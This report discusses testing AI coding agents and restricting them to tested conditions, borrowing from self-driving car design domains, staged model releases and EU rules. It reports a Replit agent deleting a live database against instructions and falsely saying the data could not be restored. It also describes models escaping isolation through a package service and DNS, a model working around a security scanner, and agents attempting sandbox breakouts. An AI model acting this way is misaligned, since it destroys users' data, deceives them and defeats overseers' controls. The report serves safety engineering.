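Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, spent more than a week building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming tools company. He had told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

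The most important fault was that an agent doing development work could write to the live database, and an engineer could have found this by checking the agent's permissions, without testing the model. Testers could also have checked whether the agent would follow the instruction, using a disposable database and a grader that checked whether the records survived. But the agent might have passed a short test. The deletion came after days of work, and Mythos 5's response to scope reminders shows how quickly an instruction can stop having an effect, at least in one model. A realistic test would have needed a long session, many repetitions and some reason for the agent to access the database. Testers could have caught the false statement about restoring the data more easily, by deleting some records and asking the agent whether it could recover them.

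The other case involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move his files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the move command can rename a file instead of moving it. Each file was therefore given the same name and overwrote the previous one.

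A test for this would have been easy to build, because it needs a few files, a location where the agent can't create a folder, and a grader that counts the files afterwards. Singh and colleagues' read-only folder is almost the same situation. Choosing that test in advance would have been harder, because creating a folder is one of many commands that can fail. A developer could cover such cases without predicting them by making each common command fail at some point in the test suite and checking each time that the user's data is intact.

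## Restricting agents to the conditions that were tested

A company can raise coverage without writing new tests by forbidding the uses that its tests leave out. In the earlier example, one job in a hundred gave the agent the live database password and carried 91% of the potential harm, so tests of the other 99 had a coverage of only 9%. If the company takes the password away, the agent does only those 99 jobs, and the same tests cover 100% of its use. A person then has to do the hundredth job. If the restriction sometimes fails, and the agent still gets the password in one out of every hundred jobs that call for it, coverage is 91%.

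### Operating limits for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars already work this way. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions they designed its driving system to handle, such as certain roads, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so test cases should at least cover all the essential scenarios in the domain.

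ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are invented:

| Scenario | For a car | For a coding agent | The developer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Light traffic on a dry street | A bug fix in a sealed container | Confirm that it stays safe |
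| Known, hazardous | Low sun that blinds a camera | A clean-up script that also deletes backups | Improve the system or exclude the scenario |
| Unknown, hazardous | A chain of events nobody imagined | The same | Search for it and estimate the remaining risk |
| Unknown, not hazardous | An odd but harmless junction | An odd but harmless folder layout | Learn about it as testing continues |

Operating limits can directly address known hazards. For example, a developer who knows that low sun is a hazard can keep the cars parked when the sun is low. The effect of these limits on unknown hazards is less certain. A smaller operating domain probably contains fewer unknown hazards, but some will remain, and ruling them out by driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles.

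### A failure inside the permitted conditions

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

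Koopman's account does not suggest that the taxi had left its permitted conditions. California had allowed Cruise to operate without safety drivers, and the taxi never exceeded 19.1 miles an hour in a 25 mile-an-hour zone. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. Koopman points to functional insufficiencies, the ISO 21448 term for shortcomings in a design that is working as built. The taxi had tracked the woman since before she stepped into the road, but it largely lost track of her after the first collision and then classified its own collision as a side impact. It would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Some Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

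Limits on roads, weather or speed would not have prevented this accident unless they kept the taxi away from other drivers. A limit on the taxi's actions might have reduced the harm. Pulling over was a safety feature meant to bring the taxi to a stable stop. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had already begun to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for the staff's confirmation before pulling over, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have avoided the dragging entirely.

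Tests should also include runs in which the agent reaches each limit, to check the fallback. If the scaffold stops an agent halfway through moving a database, or undoes its edits after a colleague has built on them, the safety measure may do more damage than the original problem.

### A permitted list for the coding agent

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the operational design domain to agents built on language models. The domain's conditions include authorisation as well as physical surroundings. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours. Every guarantee lapses outside the domain, even if the robot can physically do the task.

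For the coding agent, most of the conditions concern access. A company whose tests resemble SWE-Bench Pro V2 might write this list:

| Part of the context | Permitted | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | File editing, search, the test suite, and packages from a fixed list of versions | The scaffold offers nothing else |
| Data | Three named repositories, without customer records | The container holds only those files |
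| Length of work | One request, up to 50 minutes | The scaffold ends the run |
| Permissions | Writing to a separate branch, with no internet or live database | The container holds no other credentials |
| Instructions | A written request and one approved file of house rules | The scaffold loads only that file |
| Other agents and earlier work | No other agent on the branch, and no memory of past jobs | Each job starts from a fresh copy |

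Each entry should match something in the tests. If the longest test lasts 50 minutes, a two-hour limit would permit work that the company has no evidence about.

The last column matters because the model can't then reason its way past the limits. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends enforcing safety rules in ordinary code for this reason. For example, an agent that copies customer data into Salesforce should be able to reach only Salesforce and the system that holds the data, whatever instructions it encounters on a web page. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, such as Claude Code, from domain-specific ones with a fixed scope and only the tools they need. Applying the list above turns a general-purpose agent into something close to a domain-specific one.

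### Changes that call for new tests

A permitted list describes an agent at one moment, so the company also needs to decide which changes invalidate its results. The evidence in earlier sections suggests these rules:

| Change | Why old results may not hold | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Instructions tuned to one model can break with its successor | Everything |
| New tool, or a new version of one | Agents may keep calling tools that no longer exist | Every task in which the agent could use the tool |
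| New instructions | Advice that helps in one setting can harm in another | A sample of all tasks, checking cost and stopping as well as success |
| Wider permissions | The agent can now do harm that was impossible in the tests | New tests of that harm, in a disposable copy, before granting access |
| Memory or longer runs | Saved progress makes rare successes and rare failures more likely to add up | Long sequences of jobs |

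Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, so repeating the full evaluation after each of 20 changes a year would take 60,000 runs. Rerunning only the affected tasks takes far fewer, but May and colleagues' experiment with interpreters showed that two modest changes can together cause a collapse. A sensible compromise is a partial rerun after each small change and a full one at intervals. Running a few fixed tasks daily could also catch changes made outside the company, such as a supplier's update to an online tool.

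### Releasing in stages

Developers also restrict new models temporarily and widen access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. It relies on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model's alignment to prevent harm.
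2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model in their own work, where it can reach the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour, partly by replaying Codex sessions.
3. **External deployment.** OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, it also investigates suspicious activity across accounts.

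Releasing an agent in stages can greatly reduce the harm a failure does before anyone finds it. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 jobs and a full release would bring 10 million jobs a day. On the first day, a full release would cause about 100 failures, while a release to 1% of users would cause about one, with a 63% chance of at least one.

The smaller release provides useful evidence only if somebody notices the failure and the first users resemble the later ones. OpenAI's employees, for example, run far more agents in parallel than most outside customers do. Moving from research to internal deployment is also a large change of context, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers it a major change in risk. Good behaviour in a sealed environment is weak evidence of how a model will behave with access to Slack and live code.

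Some staged releases restrict who can use a model but not what it may do for them. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer. Such a rule may keep a model away from attackers, but an approved customer can still connect it to a system nobody tested.

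The reviews also lack a settled standard of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

### The EU's rule on modified systems

The EU AI Act makes some retesting compulsory. High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system, software architecture or intended purpose as examples. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

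The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. It also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet show the new wording.

How the rule applies to agents is unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, considers a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Whether this requires a new assessment depends partly on whether the change was anticipated in the first one. Providers therefore have a reason to define the first assessment's scope broadly, but for testing purposes a broad scope is justified only if the tests covered it.

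CERRE also describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to set its alarm thresholds. A routine update to the first system can make the second less accurate, even though nobody has modified the second. The update may not legally count as a substantial change to either system.

General-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 43 would not require new tests when a company gives it a database password.

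### Limits and open-ended work

One objection to restricting agents to tested conditions is that people value general-purpose agents because they can do things nobody planned. Usage records support this objection, since many Claude Code users turn off permission requests and a growing share of sessions involve deploying software, which often needs access to live systems.

But harm is usually concentrated in fewer jobs than usefulness is, as in the password example. A company can therefore restrict the agent's access by default and allow wider access for particular jobs, with a person in charge. This becomes less attractive as risky jobs become more common. If ten jobs in a hundred needed the password, the same rule would block a tenth of the agent's work.

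### Whether the limits hold

An agent may also fail to recognise that it has left its permitted conditions, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it treated the real internet as a simulation. Enforcing the limits in code avoids relying on the agent's judgement, but it only works for conditions that a program can easily check, such as whether a web address is allowed. A program can't easily detect that a test file contains real customer records, or that a request has become too ambiguous to act on.

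Technical barriers can also have gaps. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, models that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet through an internal software package service. They also passed messages between agents by writing files to that service. In September, an agent in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

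A sequence of permitted steps can also have a forbidden result. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that worked around a security scanner, with that purpose explicit in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and added monitoring of whole trajectories. A list of permitted actions therefore needs to be combined with monitoring, and each needs its own tests.

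### Agents from other organisations

Limits are hardest to set when an agent deals with other organisations' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can test the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, but none can test the joint system alone because none can accurately simulate the others' agents. The framework proposes a shared test environment for this case. In open environments, an agent meets unknown counterparts with no common rules, and its owner may not even know whether a counterpart is an AI agent.

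For open environments, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterpart may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. One option is to restrict the agent to a few tools, narrow goals, set procedures and fixed message formats. Testers then attack the system, first as a hostile counterpart and then by taking the place of the agent's own model and trying to break out of its limits. The second test is especially useful because it checks those limits without depending on how one model behaves. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting agent is much less general, and suggest the approach for straightforward work such as processing claims.

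Agents could instead join voluntary systems that verify identities and record reputations, but Reid and colleagues consider these largely immature. Even a locked-down agent can't know everything about its counterparts, because the content at a permitted address can change. Mythos 5's malicious package, for instance, reached outside systems through an ordinary public registry. The coding agent's list therefore permits fixed versions of packages rather than the whole registry.

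### Missing evidence

Nobody appears to have measured how many agent failures such limits prevent in ordinary use. Some of the benefit is clear without an experiment, since an agent can't use a database password it doesn't have. But limits also make more tasks impossible, and agents may respond by forging a missing library or trying to break out of the sandbox, as some did in the tests described earlier. Results from an unrestricted agent may therefore not apply to a restricted one, so a company should run its tests with the limits in place.

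A developer could measure the overall effect by assigning sessions at random to narrow or wide permissions, then counting harmful actions, unfinished jobs and attempts to evade the limits. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of harmful sessions in the two groups, and both are small, the number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Detecting a fall from two harmful sessions in 1,000 to one would take about 23,500 sessions per group. Anthropic has already analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in a single study, so a large developer could run this experiment, but most of its customers could not.
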